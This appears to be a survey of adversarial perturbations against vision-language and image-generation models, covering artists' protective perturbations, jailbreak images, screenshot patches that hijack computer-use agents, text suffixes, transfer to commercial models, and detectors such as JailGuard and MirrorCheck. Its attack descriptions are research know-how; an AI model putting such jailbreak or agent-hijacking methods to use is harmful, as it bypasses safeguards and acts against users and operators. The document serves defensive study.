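# Detecting adversarially perturbed inputs to generative models, and perturbing web content to resist AI training

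## How small changes to an input affect a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces new images, sound or text after training on a large collection of existing ones. Many also take images, recordings or documents as input. These models respond to details that people do not notice, so anyone who can compute the right details can change what a model does. An adversarial input is an image, recording or text that an attacker has altered slightly to make a trained model misbehave. Artists and publishers use the same sensitivity to protect their work. Before putting a picture online, they add a protective perturbation, a slight change meant to keep models from usefully learning from the picture or editing it.

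Researchers first noticed the effect in image classifiers, which only label pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network labelled correctly and searched for the tiny change to each that would most increase the network's error. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person, but the network labelled a whole set of them "ostrich". The researchers also tested a classifier on handwritten digits. It still got about half of them right when heavy random noise made them hardly readable, but computed changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change matters far more than its size because an image consists of many thousands of numbers. The effects of random changes to those numbers mostly cancel out, while computed changes all push the output the same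 way.

### Encoders and the models that use them

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image, a sound or a text into numbers, called features, that the rest of the model uses. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common design for images, which cuts the picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 squares. It then averages neighbouring results, so that the language part of the model receives 256 lists, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The language part works from those lists alone, so a change to the image that alters them changes how the model represents the image, even if a person can't see any difference.

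A vision-language model takes images together with text. LLaVA, an early open example from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), passes an image through an encoder and multiplies the resulting features by a trained matrix to give them the same form as the vectors that represent words. The language model can then answer questions about the picture much as it would about a paragraph. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a model that does not generate text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP's image and text encoders together on 400 million captioned pictures in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), so that the features of a picture lie close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. CLIP-style models can therefore score how well a picture and a text match.

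Most protective tools for artists target latent diffusion models, which generate images. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design, in which an encoder first compresses each training image into a much smaller block of numbers called the latent. The encoder of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model of this kind, turns a 256-by-256 image into a 4 × 32 × 32 block (*Where Flow Matching Leaks*, 2026), reducing 196,608 numbers to 4,096. The training program adds random noise to the latent, and a second network, the denoiser, learns to predict that noise using the caption. To make a new image, the trained model starts from pure noise, removes it step by step guided by a prompt, and passes the result through a decoder that turns it into pixels.

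Rombach and colleagues count it as an advantage that developers can train the encoder once and reuse it in many models. This also helps anyone who wants to disturb those models, because the encoder is the easier part to disturb. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) left out the encoder and computed changes directly on the latents. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the result, meaning that they trained the existing model further on a small set of pictures. The changes did much less damage than changes computed through the encoder. In *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) report a similar finding from another group, which held even for larger changes.

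An encoder that lets a computed change through can still damp nearly all random noise. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025) reports that, in an encoder of this type, the relative error grew about forty times more slowly in the latent than in the pixels as the noise rose from a very faint level.

Some image generators have a different structure. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) covers a family of models that build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. Other developers train diffusion models directly on pixels. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training from scratch on pixels is substantially slower than training on latents, and proposed starting with latents and switching to pixels late in training. After the switch, the model no longer has the encoder that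 many protective perturbations target.

### Computing a perturbation and limiting its size

A perturbation is a small change computed to alter how a model processes an input while leaving the input nearly the same to a person. If x is the original image and δ (delta) the change, the perturbed image is

x′ = x + δ, with the size of δ no larger than ε.

The limit ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. A program searches within this limit for the δ that most raises or lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from some result. In an untargeted attack, the program maximises the difference between the model's outputs for x and x′, without aiming for a particular wrong output. In a targeted attack, it minimises the distance to a chosen result. For example, it might bring the features of a cat photograph as close as possible to those of a picture of a truck.

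The usual search relies on the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how much the loss would change if that value moved a little. The program moves all the values one small step in the direction that changes the loss as intended, reduces any change that exceeds the allowed limit, and repeats. An early method takes only one step. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on a photograph that a classifier labelled "robin" with 98.23% confidence. After a single step that changed each pixel by at most 4/255, which is invisible to the eye, the label was wrong.

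Fractions like this come from how computers store colour. Each pixel normally has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 16/255 lets each value change by up to 16 in either direction, about 6% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. Every value in the picture can change by the full 16 at once. This scheme fits text less well, because a letter cannot change by 6%, and perturbing text means swapping characters or words.

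A per-pixel budget is easy to state and enforce, but it is a poor guide to what people see. Speckle of sixteen steps per pixel can be invisible in dense brushwork but spoil a flat wash of colour. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, give the example of blur, which can greatly change how a picture looks while the usual pixel-by-pixel sum changes only slightly. They collected 484,000 human judgements, mostly by asking people which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Distances computed from the inner layers of image classifiers matched these judgements much better than traditional measures did.

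The resulting measure is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). According to *AEROBLADE* (2024), a program feeds both images through a trained classifier, takes the activations at several layers, scales them by learned weights, measures the difference at each layer, averages it over the picture and adds up the layers. Two identical images score zero. Peng and colleagues report that Glaze, a tool against style mimicry (using a generative model to produce new images in a particular artist's style), limits the LPIPS distance instead of the per-pixel change. This limit is more sensible for a painter, but it doesn't guarantee that the changes will be invisible. The human judges looked at patches of 64 by 64 pixels, not at whole paintings, and Peng and colleagues also cite researchers who found that supposedly imperceptible perturbations remained visible.

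### When the model reads the input and when it trains on it

A perturbation can act at inference or during training. An inference-time perturbation acts when a trained model processes the input. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed, so anyone with a copy of the model can try a change, look at the output and try again. A training-time perturbation acts when someone trains a model on the perturbed work, and the damage appears later in what that model generates. Data poisoning, which means placing altered examples in training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly, is of this second kind. Protective perturbations can be of either kind. A photographer who wants to stop strangers from editing a portrait with an existing model needs an inference-time effect, while a painter who fears imitation by a fine-tuned model needs a training-time one.

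Training-time perturbations are the harder ones to aim. Yang and colleagues write the owner's task as one problem nested inside another:

maximise over δ { minimise over θ { L(x + δ; θ) } }

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and L for the training loss, which in a diffusion model is the gap between the noise added and the noise predicted. The trainer adjusts θ to make L small. The owner wants a δ that keeps L large even after training, and must choose it before training starts. Solving this exactly would mean rerunning the training for every candidate δ. Yang and colleagues note that in practice researchers often drop the inner training problem. They maximise the loss of a model they already have and hope that the perturbation still works on a model in training. Anti-DreamBooth, a method for protecting photographs of people, comes closer to the real problem by alternating between training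 a stand-in model a little and updating the perturbation.

The owner also has to guess what the stand-in should be. The future model may have a different encoder, or none. The trainer may rewrite the captions, and Peng and colleagues describe work in which perturbations tailored to particular prompts could fail with other prompts. The owner also doesn't know whether the trainer will crop or resize the images, or will adjust all the weights or only a small add-on. For a tool such as Nightshade, which targets base models (general models trained on very large datasets before anyone adapts them), the owner also doesn't know how many clean pictures of the same subject the training data will include alongside the perturbed ones.

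However, a perturbation that works during training can have a deeper effect than one applied to a finished model's input, because an altered input cannot change what the model has already learned. Yang and colleagues found that perturbed images somewhat reduced the quality of results from an editing method that involves no training, but by less than the same kind of perturbation does in fine-tuning.

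### The operator, the owner and the trainer

Three parties have a stake in these perturbations. The first is the operator, who runs a finished model and screens what users send to it. Operators know their model completely and can collect plenty of ordinary inputs for comparison, but they do not know how an attacker made a given adversarial input. They must deploy the model and its detector first, and attackers can then probe both. If a detector fails, the operator can replace it the next day.

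The owner holds the rights to a work, has the clean original and chooses the protection. Owners know little about the models that will process their work. They too must move first, and their position is worse because they move only once. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, describe a "first-mover disadvantage" in which the owner fixes the perturbation at release, and everyone who downloads the file can process it afterwards with whatever tools exist by then. An owner who learns of a better protection tool can use it on new pictures but not on copies already in circulation. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) makes the same point about removal, noting that once someone has stripped the protection from an image, nothing can secure it again.

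The trainer collects data and trains or fine-tunes a model on it. Trainers know the model, the captions and the settings, and they act after the images have been perturbed. They usually lack the clean originals, so they cannot subtract the perturbation, and they may not know which images carry one. Glaze and the similar tool Mist are public, so a trainer can partly make up for this by running either one on their own pictures and studying the difference between the versions.

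Who counts as the attacker depends on the setting. Peng and colleagues call the owner of the pictures the defender and the unauthorised trainer the attacker. A trainer with a licence for the same pictures would call them poisoned data, though the calculation that produced them could be identical. The hardest test also depends on the setting. In research on attacks, the worst case a defence should survive is an attacker with full access to the target model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that the hardest case for owners is having no access to the model, since they can rarely inspect the system that will process their work.

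### Transfer, purification and error rates

An owner or attacker without access to the target model depends on transfer, the degree to which a perturbation computed on one model also works on another. In their first experiments, Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations transferred, but unevenly. They perturbed images of digits until one network misclassified all of them. A smaller network of the same type then misclassified 20.3% of those images, and a network of a different design misclassified 2.7%. Researchers call access to the whole target model white-box, partial knowledge grey-box, and no view of its internals black-box. An owner who knows that many image generators share one public encoder has grey-box knowledge and is much better off than one who knows nothing.

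Purification is any processing of an input that removes or weakens a perturbation. Saving a picture as a JPEG sometimes does this. Yang and colleagues describe a more thorough method, which adds enough random noise to swamp the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove both. The picture's broad structure survives, but fine detail may change.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Examples are an attacker computing an input that both misleads a model and evades the operator's detector, and a trainer choosing a purification method because it works against Glaze. Peng and colleagues count even ordinary JPEG compression as adaptive, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues reserve the word for countermeasures that target the protection. The narrower sense is more useful, because websites compress pictures without any thought of protection, and surviving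 compression is little evidence that a protection would survive an informed opponent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that most protections have faced mainly opponents who adapt weakly or not at all.

Detectors have their own performance measures. Suppose an operator tests a detector on 100 perturbed images and 1,000 clean ones, and it flags 90 of the perturbed images and 50 of the clean ones. Its true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of perturbed inputs it flags, here 90%. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, here 5%. Its precision is the share of flagged inputs that are perturbed, here 90 out of 140, or about 64%. The same detector would have much lower precision on a service where only one image in ten thousand is perturbed.

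## What a perturbed input can make a model do

Researchers have demonstrated three main effects of perturbed inputs. The model may describe a picture falsely, for example by calling a tank an ambulance. It may give an answer that it would normally refuse (a jailbreak), or follow an instruction that the user never gave, which matters most when the model controls a computer. Some attacks only waste resources. The images in *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) do this by making a model write at great length. They made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro write 22.7% and 30.6% more words, respectively, than an earlier attack of the same type did.

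An attacker can perturb an image, text or sound given to the model. Images are easier to attack than text, partly because pixel values can vary in tiny steps and an attacker can use the gradient to adjust all of them at once. Words have no values in between, so an attacker using text has to work by trial and error.

Images also leave far more room for changes than text does. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the two for MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model in which a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up as much of the input as 32 words. The number of possible pictures of that size has more than 362,000 digits, while the number of ways to choose 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000 has 129 digits.

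### Answers the model would normally refuse

Qi and colleagues altered a picture of a panda to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They paired the altered image with each of 40 harmful requests and read ten answers to each request. They repeated the test with larger perturbation budgets, with no limit on the perturbation, and with optimised text in place of the image. The table gives the percentage of answers that fulfilled the request.

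| Input | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Image, 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Image, 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Image, 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimised text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

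"Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models" describes an image optimized to make MiniGPT-4 produce 66 derogatory sentences. None of the sentences dealt with crime, yet the image also made the model more likely to comply with requests involving crime. Adversarial text optimized for the same purpose took about twelve times as much computation and was mostly less effective, though Qi and colleagues warn that better search methods could narrow the gap. MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it fulfilled half of the violent requests even with an unperturbed image. A version of LLaVA with stronger safety training was less prone to harmful output before the attack but was still vulnerable. On a separate set of prompts, the share of its outputs that were toxic rose from 9.2% to 52.3%.

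Purifying the images with a diffusion model reduced MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic outputs, but unevenly. For the 64/255 image, the rate fell from 67.2% to between 30% and 39%, close to the 34.8% for a clean image. For the fainter 16/255 image, two of the three noise levels only reduced the rate from 53.6% to between 48% and 50%. These images had not been designed to survive purification.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, repeated the 2023 method on Qwen2-VL, a newer open model, and harmful answers fell from 18.4% to 1.0%. But an attack that optimised an image and a piece of text together succeeded on Qwen2-VL 97.8% of the time.

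### False descriptions

A false description is easier to produce, because the attacker can ignore the language part of the model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, computed their perturbations using only the vision encoder, which holds 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four small open models they tested. Perturbing an image this way took about 100 seconds on Qwen2.5-VL, one of the four, while more than 20 minutes of computation through the whole model had produced nothing usable.

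In one experiment, researchers perturbed 1,000 photographs and asked each model for a one-sentence description. Perturbations meant only to make the description wrong succeeded in at least 93% of cases on every model, even at the smallest budget of 5% of the pixel range (about 13/255). Steering the description towards a second, randomly chosen photograph was much harder. Across the three budgets, this worked in 41% to 47% of cases on Granite-Vision, 26% to 30% on FastVLM, 9% to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL and about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

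The high figures are uncertain because a small language model judged whether two descriptions differed in meaning, and Zini and colleagues do not report how often it found a difference between two descriptions of the same unaltered photograph. The attacker also needs a copy of the encoder, and the researchers left transfer to other models for future work.

### Instructions the user never gave

Making a model output a chosen phrase is harder still. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) tried to insert phrases, such as a web address, into the answers of four open models with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Of 6,615 answers, 66.4% differed measurably from the answer for the clean image, but only 50 contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and two contained the phrase itself. Most of the successes came from screenshots and documents, where models are already likely to copy out text. A stronger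 attack is possible, because this one passed the signal through a general-purpose network that partly erased the message. Still, the gap between how often the answer changed and how often the phrase appeared shows why an operator should ask what a reported "success rate" counts.

Attackers do much better when they tune an image to a known model. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that use a model to interpret screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. They perturbed a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a social media post. When an agent built on the open model Llama 3.2 Vision took a screenshot containing the patch, it produced commands that exhausted the computer's memory or opened a website of the attacker's choice.

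Patches computed for a single screenshot never worked on other screens. Patches computed over many requests and screens worked on new ones every time when the model always output its most likely words, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled words at random. They failed on a model from the same family that had not been used to compute them.

Even when the model produces the attacker's command, the computer may not carry it out. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) followed 600 cases on five open models from the screenshot to the final state of the machine. The model produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases, the agent software accepted it as a valid action in 47.0%, and files or services changed in 20.3%. One model wrote the attacker's text every time without causing any change, while another caused the intended change in 55.8% of cases. A patch that worked in 11 of 12 trials at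 its original place on the page failed in all 96 trials when moved to eight other positions.

### Text suffixes and sound

In text, the usual attack is an optimised suffix, a string of words or fragments that a program finds by trial and adds to the end of a request. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023. They computed suffixes on open models and used them to jailbreak commercial ones, including ChatGPT and Claude (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*). Anyone who reads the request can see the suffix, so it isn't a perturbation in the sense of a change that people overlook. It still matters to an operator because software submits many requests that nobody reads.

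Newer models and the filters around them resist optimised text better. The strongest attack in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) succeeded on 46.7% of requests to GPT-4.1 but 18.7% of requests to GPT-5. None of the other methods exceeded 1.7% on GPT-5. The paper attributes the drop mainly to a separate filter that checks the model's output.

Sound is more like images than like text, because a recording is a long series of numbers that can change in small steps. Liu and Lao cite work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who perturbed images and sounds to act as instructions to LLaVA and to PandaGPT, a model that accepts audio.

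### The disagreement over transfer

Researchers disagree about whether image attacks work on models other than the ones they were computed for. Qi and colleagues reused an image made for MiniGPT-4 on another open model, InstructBLIP, and the share of toxic outputs rose from 34.2% to 57.5%. But this was the most effective of several images they tried on this pair of models. Producing toxic text is also a weaker result than fulfilling a harmful request.

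Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran a much larger test on more than 40 open models. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, and an image made for eight models at once jailbroke all eight. Almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. The exceptions were models that started from the same weights as the attacked model and differed only in some extra training data. On these, the score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that failing to find transferable images does not prove that none exist.

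Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation using two networks that give the same output for every input. The first turns an input x into internal numbers φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second stores the same information in rotated form, with its weights rotated to match. A change to the input therefore affects both outputs equally, but a change δ to the internal numbers shifts the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If δ is the most damaging change for the first network and Q is random, the effect on the second is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large, where H is how many internal numbers each network has. For H = 4,096, that is little more than 1%, and the second output is as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the same one.

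On this view, text is the real input of a vision-language model, and an image acts more like a change to the model's internal numbers. Text attacks should then transfer between models better than image attacks, and they did, though inconsistently. When Gupta and colleagues tried suffixes computed on two vision-language models on 14 others, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% of requests.

Cui and colleagues later produced an image that does transfer to other models. They searched for one that kept working when randomly shifted, rotated or resized, and they scored answers by meaning instead of exact wording. On five open models not used in the search, harmful answers to one set of requests rose from 6.0% to 52.2%. Part of that increase came from rewording the requests. In a related test on four of these models, the new wording alone raised the rate from about 6% to about 25%, and adding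 the image raised it to 57.6%. The image is also easy to notice, since it consists of visible patterns that resemble letters.

Much of the disagreement about whether perturbations transfer between models comes from grouping different effects together. The perturbations that failed to transfer were jailbreaks, which have to change how the language part of the model responds to a request. Perturbations that make a model describe an image falsely transfer much better, probably because encoders trained on similar captioned photographs have to identify the same content in a photograph.

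### Closed commercial models

Perturbations computed on open models can mislead commercial ones. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on five open models at 16/255 and sent the images to commercial services in August 2026. Three versions of GPT-5.6 described the attacker's chosen picture in 56% to 61% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 76% and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 81%. In a smaller test on six slightly older models, saving the images as JPEGs reduced the attack's average success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%, while the strongest purifier reduced it to 58.7%.

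These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. Jia and colleagues accepted any description that another model scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for similarity to the target, which roughly means that the main subject matched. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results for a threshold of 0.9, at which its best attack succeeded in only 3% to 15% of cases. Both papers tested an older method, M-Attack, on GPT-5.4, and it succeeded in 21.9% of cases at the 0.5 threshold and 0.3% at 0.9. The 0.5 threshold is more relevant to a service that moderates images, because getting the main subject wrong is enough to let a forbidden picture through.

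The evidence for jailbreaks is weaker. Cui and colleagues' image, together with the reworded requests, raised the average rate of harmful answers from 20% to 32% across three small or older commercial models. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports average jailbreak rates of 17% on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro at a budget of 32/255, but compares them with an earlier attack, not with clean images. A model that resists one attack may also not resist another. In *PHANTOM* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 resisted the image attack that worked best on most other models but were particularly vulnerable to a different one.

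*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested images meant to make a shopping agent ignore the user's price limit. On GPT-4o, the images worked in 13% to 16% of cases when computed on one open model and in 41% when computed on two (figures rounded in the paper). So keeping a model's weights secret does not stop perturbed images from making it give false descriptions or base decisions on those descriptions. Secrecy gives more protection against subtle jailbreak images and patches that carry a whole command, which have mostly failed on models they were not computed on.

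### Visible text in images

An attacker can also put written text in an image. FigStep, which does this with typed text, obtained harmful answers to 66.5% of requests in Cui and colleagues' tests on five open models, compared with 40.6% without an attack. It needed no access to any model's weights. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) tests agents with forged system alerts, dialog boxes and document stamps, all of which a person could read.

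These attacks call for other defences. Text-recognition software can extract the words and pass them to an ordinary text filter, but a pattern of slightly altered pixels contains no text to extract. A detector that looks for unnatural pixel patterns is unlikely to flag a cleanly typed sentence. Some attacks fall between these two types. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose the position, size and colouring of written instructions so that people would overlook them but the model could still read them.

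Aichberger and colleagues suggest a defence for agents that could work against both kinds of attack. A separate checker would compare the agent's next action with the user's request without taking the screen as input, so nothing in an image could influence it.

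## Choosing a signal that separates perturbed inputs from clean ones

A detector gives each input a score, such as the amount of fine speckle in a picture, and flags the input before the model acts on it if the score passes a threshold. This works only if perturbed inputs tend to score differently from clean ones. The score can come from the file alone, from the model's answers, or from the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. These options require different degrees of access to the model and miss different attacks.

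Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the detection threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen perturbed input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Below 0.5, clean inputs tend to get the more suspicious scores. Accuracy, the share of inputs that a detector classifies correctly, is easier to understand, but it depends on the threshold and on how many of the test inputs are perturbed.

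### Statistics of the image itself

Photographs are regular in ways that perturbations usually are not. Neighbouring pixels mostly have similar values, and sharp changes mostly follow the outlines of objects. A program that computes a perturbation chooses pixel values for their effect on the model, and the calculation does not preserve these regularities. The result is usually faint speckle, which makes smooth areas vary rapidly from pixel to pixel and adds tiny edges that point in all directions.

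*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each image with 51 numbers that should reflect such speckle. Nine come from a Fourier transform, which separates slow variation across the picture from rapid variation, and they measure how much energy falls into each frequency band and how evenly it is spread. Another 39 describe how sharply brightness changes at each pixel and in which direction. The last three measure the density of edges, the average texture, and the distance between the picture and a reference set of normal ones. A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then learns from labelled examples which combinations indicate a perturbation. The detector never runs the model it protects, so it needs little computation and works with any model.

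When the training and test images came from the same attack, classifier accuracy was 97.8% to 99.85%. Results on unfamiliar attacks varied more. In the worst case, a small neural network trained on one attack classified only 86.17% of images correctly on a ready-made collection of adversarial images, although its AUROC there was 0.99. The scores evidently still ranked perturbed images above clean ones, but the threshold that suited the first attack did not suit the second.

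Yang and colleagues also tried the detector on jailbreak images made with the method Qi and colleagues had used against MiniGPT-4. For each of four perturbation budgets, they combined 500 perturbed images with 500 clean photographs, trained the detector on four-fifths of the images, and tested it on the rest.

| Perturbation budget | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 86.82% | 0.930 |
| 32/255 | 92.41% | 0.958 |
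| 64/255 | 94.83% | 0.970 |
| No limit | 98.20% | 0.987 |

Small perturbations are harder to detect because they are smaller relative to the natural differences between photographs. A picture of gravel, for example, naturally contains far more rapid variation than a picture of fog. The energy of a speckle pattern grows with the square of its strength, so the same pattern has sixteen times as much energy at 64/255 as at 16/255. At 64/255 it may push a picture of fog outside the range of ordinary photographs, but at 16/255 the perturbed fog may still look smoother than clean gravel.

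The accuracy figures give a rough idea of how much the scores of clean and perturbed images overlap. If the two sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 86.82% would put their centres about 2.2 standard deviations apart, and 98.20% would put them about 4.2 apart. *FeatureLens* also proves that a simple linear rule can separate clean images from perturbed ones. But the proof assumes that the perturbation moves the 51 numbers by more than they vary among ordinary images, which is uncertain at small budgets. It also builds the rule from an image and its perturbed copy, and an operator never has both.

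Film grain, heavy sharpening and the dot pattern in a scanned magazine can change the same statistics in clean images, because they also add rapid variation. The clean pictures in the jailbreak test all came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, so the test gives little idea of how often a detector would flag clean screenshots or scans. An attacker could also avoid speckle by restricting the perturbation to smooth changes. Yang and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows the 51 features.

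### Stability under small changes

A detector can also exploit the fact that optimised perturbations are often fragile. The attacker's program tunes thousands of pixel values together, so a slight blur may spoil their combined effect, while a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. In 2017, Xu, Evans and Qi used this in a method called feature squeezing, which runs an image classifier on the original picture and a simplified copy, and flags the picture if the two outputs differ too much. One way to simplify a picture is to use fewer shades. With 8 shades per colour channel instead of 256, all red values from 96 to 127 become the same, so raising a value from 110 to 126 doesn't change the simplified copy.

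Labels are easy to compare, but most vision-language models answer in sentences, and harmless changes to a picture can alter the wording. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) adapted feature squeezing by comparing the model's captions for the original and simplified pictures. This adaptation was only 51% to 65% accurate across five models, and guessing would have scored 50% because half of the test images were perturbed.

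*JailGuard*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), compares more copies and compares the answers by meaning. The program makes eight variants of each input and sends them all to the model. For images, it chooses at random among rotating the picture, blurring it and reducing the number of shades. It then converts each answer into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and computes how similar each answer is to every other.

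Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that there are only three answers. The first two are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The first answer's similarities to all three, including itself, are 1, 0.9 and 0.2, and the third answer's are 0.2, 0.2 and 1. Dividing each row by its sum gives the proportions 0.476, 0.429 and 0.095 for the first answer, and 0.143, 0.143 and 0.714 for the third. JailGuard compares such rows using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions P differs from another, Q:

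D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(k) × ln( P(k) / Q(k) )

For these two rows the divergence is 0.85. If all three answers had a similarity of 0.95 to one another, it would be about 0.001. For images, JailGuard flags the input if any pair of answers has a divergence above 0.025. It also flags an input if the model refuses all eight variants, since eight refusals would otherwise look like perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on MiniGPT-4 with 600 harmless images and 400 attack images, half of them perturbed and half containing written instructions. It flagged 88.25% of the attacks and classified 82.90% of all images correctly. These figures and its precision of 74% imply that it also flagged about 124 of the 600 harmless images, or 21%. The results may somewhat overstate JailGuard's performance, because the researchers chose the threshold and the mix of changes using 70% of the data, then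 reported results on the whole set.

Running the model eight times for each input takes a lot of compute, although Zhang and colleagues found little loss of accuracy with four variants. The method also depends on the model giving consistent answers to harmless inputs. A request for a poem about a picture may produce eight different poems, and turning a page of text upside down can change what the model reads. A perturbation that still works after all the changes goes undetected because the eight answers agree. Cui and colleagues' transferable jailbreak image might escape detection this way, since they optimised it to keep working when shifted, rotated or resized.

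### Agreement between the picture and its description

A false description contradicts the picture, and a detector can look for that contradiction directly. The obvious method is to score how well the picture and caption match using a CLIP-style model. Fares and colleagues found that this detected perturbed images with only 51% to 62% accuracy. They point to earlier research showing that such models often treat a sentence as a bag of words and capture little of who does what to whom.

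Their own detector, MirrorCheck, compares two pictures instead:

1. The vision-language model describes the input picture.
2. An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, makes a new picture from that description.
3. One or more image encoders turn both pictures into features.
4. The detector measures how similar the features are, and flags the input if the similarity is too low.

If an attacker has made the model describe a photograph of a tank as an ambulance, the generator draws an ambulance, which does not match the photograph. The detector needs only the model's answer, so it also works with a commercial model whose weights are secret.

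With five encoders, the average similarity for BLIP-2, an open captioning model, was about 0.70 for clean pictures and 0.44 for pictures from one targeted attack. MirrorCheck correctly classified 94% of a balanced set of these pictures. On MiniGPT-4, the averages were 0.61 and 0.52, and accuracy was 67%. Individual scores also varied widely. In a test on BLIP-2 with a single encoder, one clean picture scored 0.151 and one perturbed picture scored 0.827. A short caption leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so the generator can produce a quite different picture even when the caption is accurate.

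The choice of encoder can reverse the result. On UniDiffuser, another open model, a version of CLIP called ViT-B/32 gave perturbed pictures a higher average similarity (0.807) than clean ones (0.750), and accuracy fell to 37%. The attacker had probably computed the perturbation on this same encoder. If so, its features for both the perturbed tank and the generated picture of an ambulance would resemble those of an ambulance, so the two pictures would score as similar and the false description would appear correct.

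Fares and colleagues therefore use several encoders, choose them at random for each input, and add slight random noise to their weights. They tested this against an attacker who tries to mislead the model while keeping the similarity high. With seven or more encoders, the detector was right more than 98% of the time, but the test used only ten pairs of starting and target images. In a second test with a different attack and one to five encoders, all known to the attacker, accuracy ranged from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 85%. Fares and colleagues nevertheless conclude that MirrorCheck is robust. Accuracy was usually higher when the attacker did not know all of the encoders.

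The full process takes about 15 seconds per image, or 1.2 seconds if the generator uses 10 steps instead of 50, with a small loss of accuracy. Its main weakness is that it can miss jailbreaks, which don't have to make the model misdescribe the image. For example, if the model describes a perturbed picture of a panda correctly and then answers a dangerous question, the generated picture will also show a panda.

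### Responses to many general prompts

A CLIP-style model can compare one picture with any number of short texts, and the pattern of scores contains more information than the best match alone. An attacker who wants the model to label a ship as a frog raises the score for "frog" and lowers the one for "ship". The attack does not need to keep the picture's scores for unrelated texts in their usual proportions.

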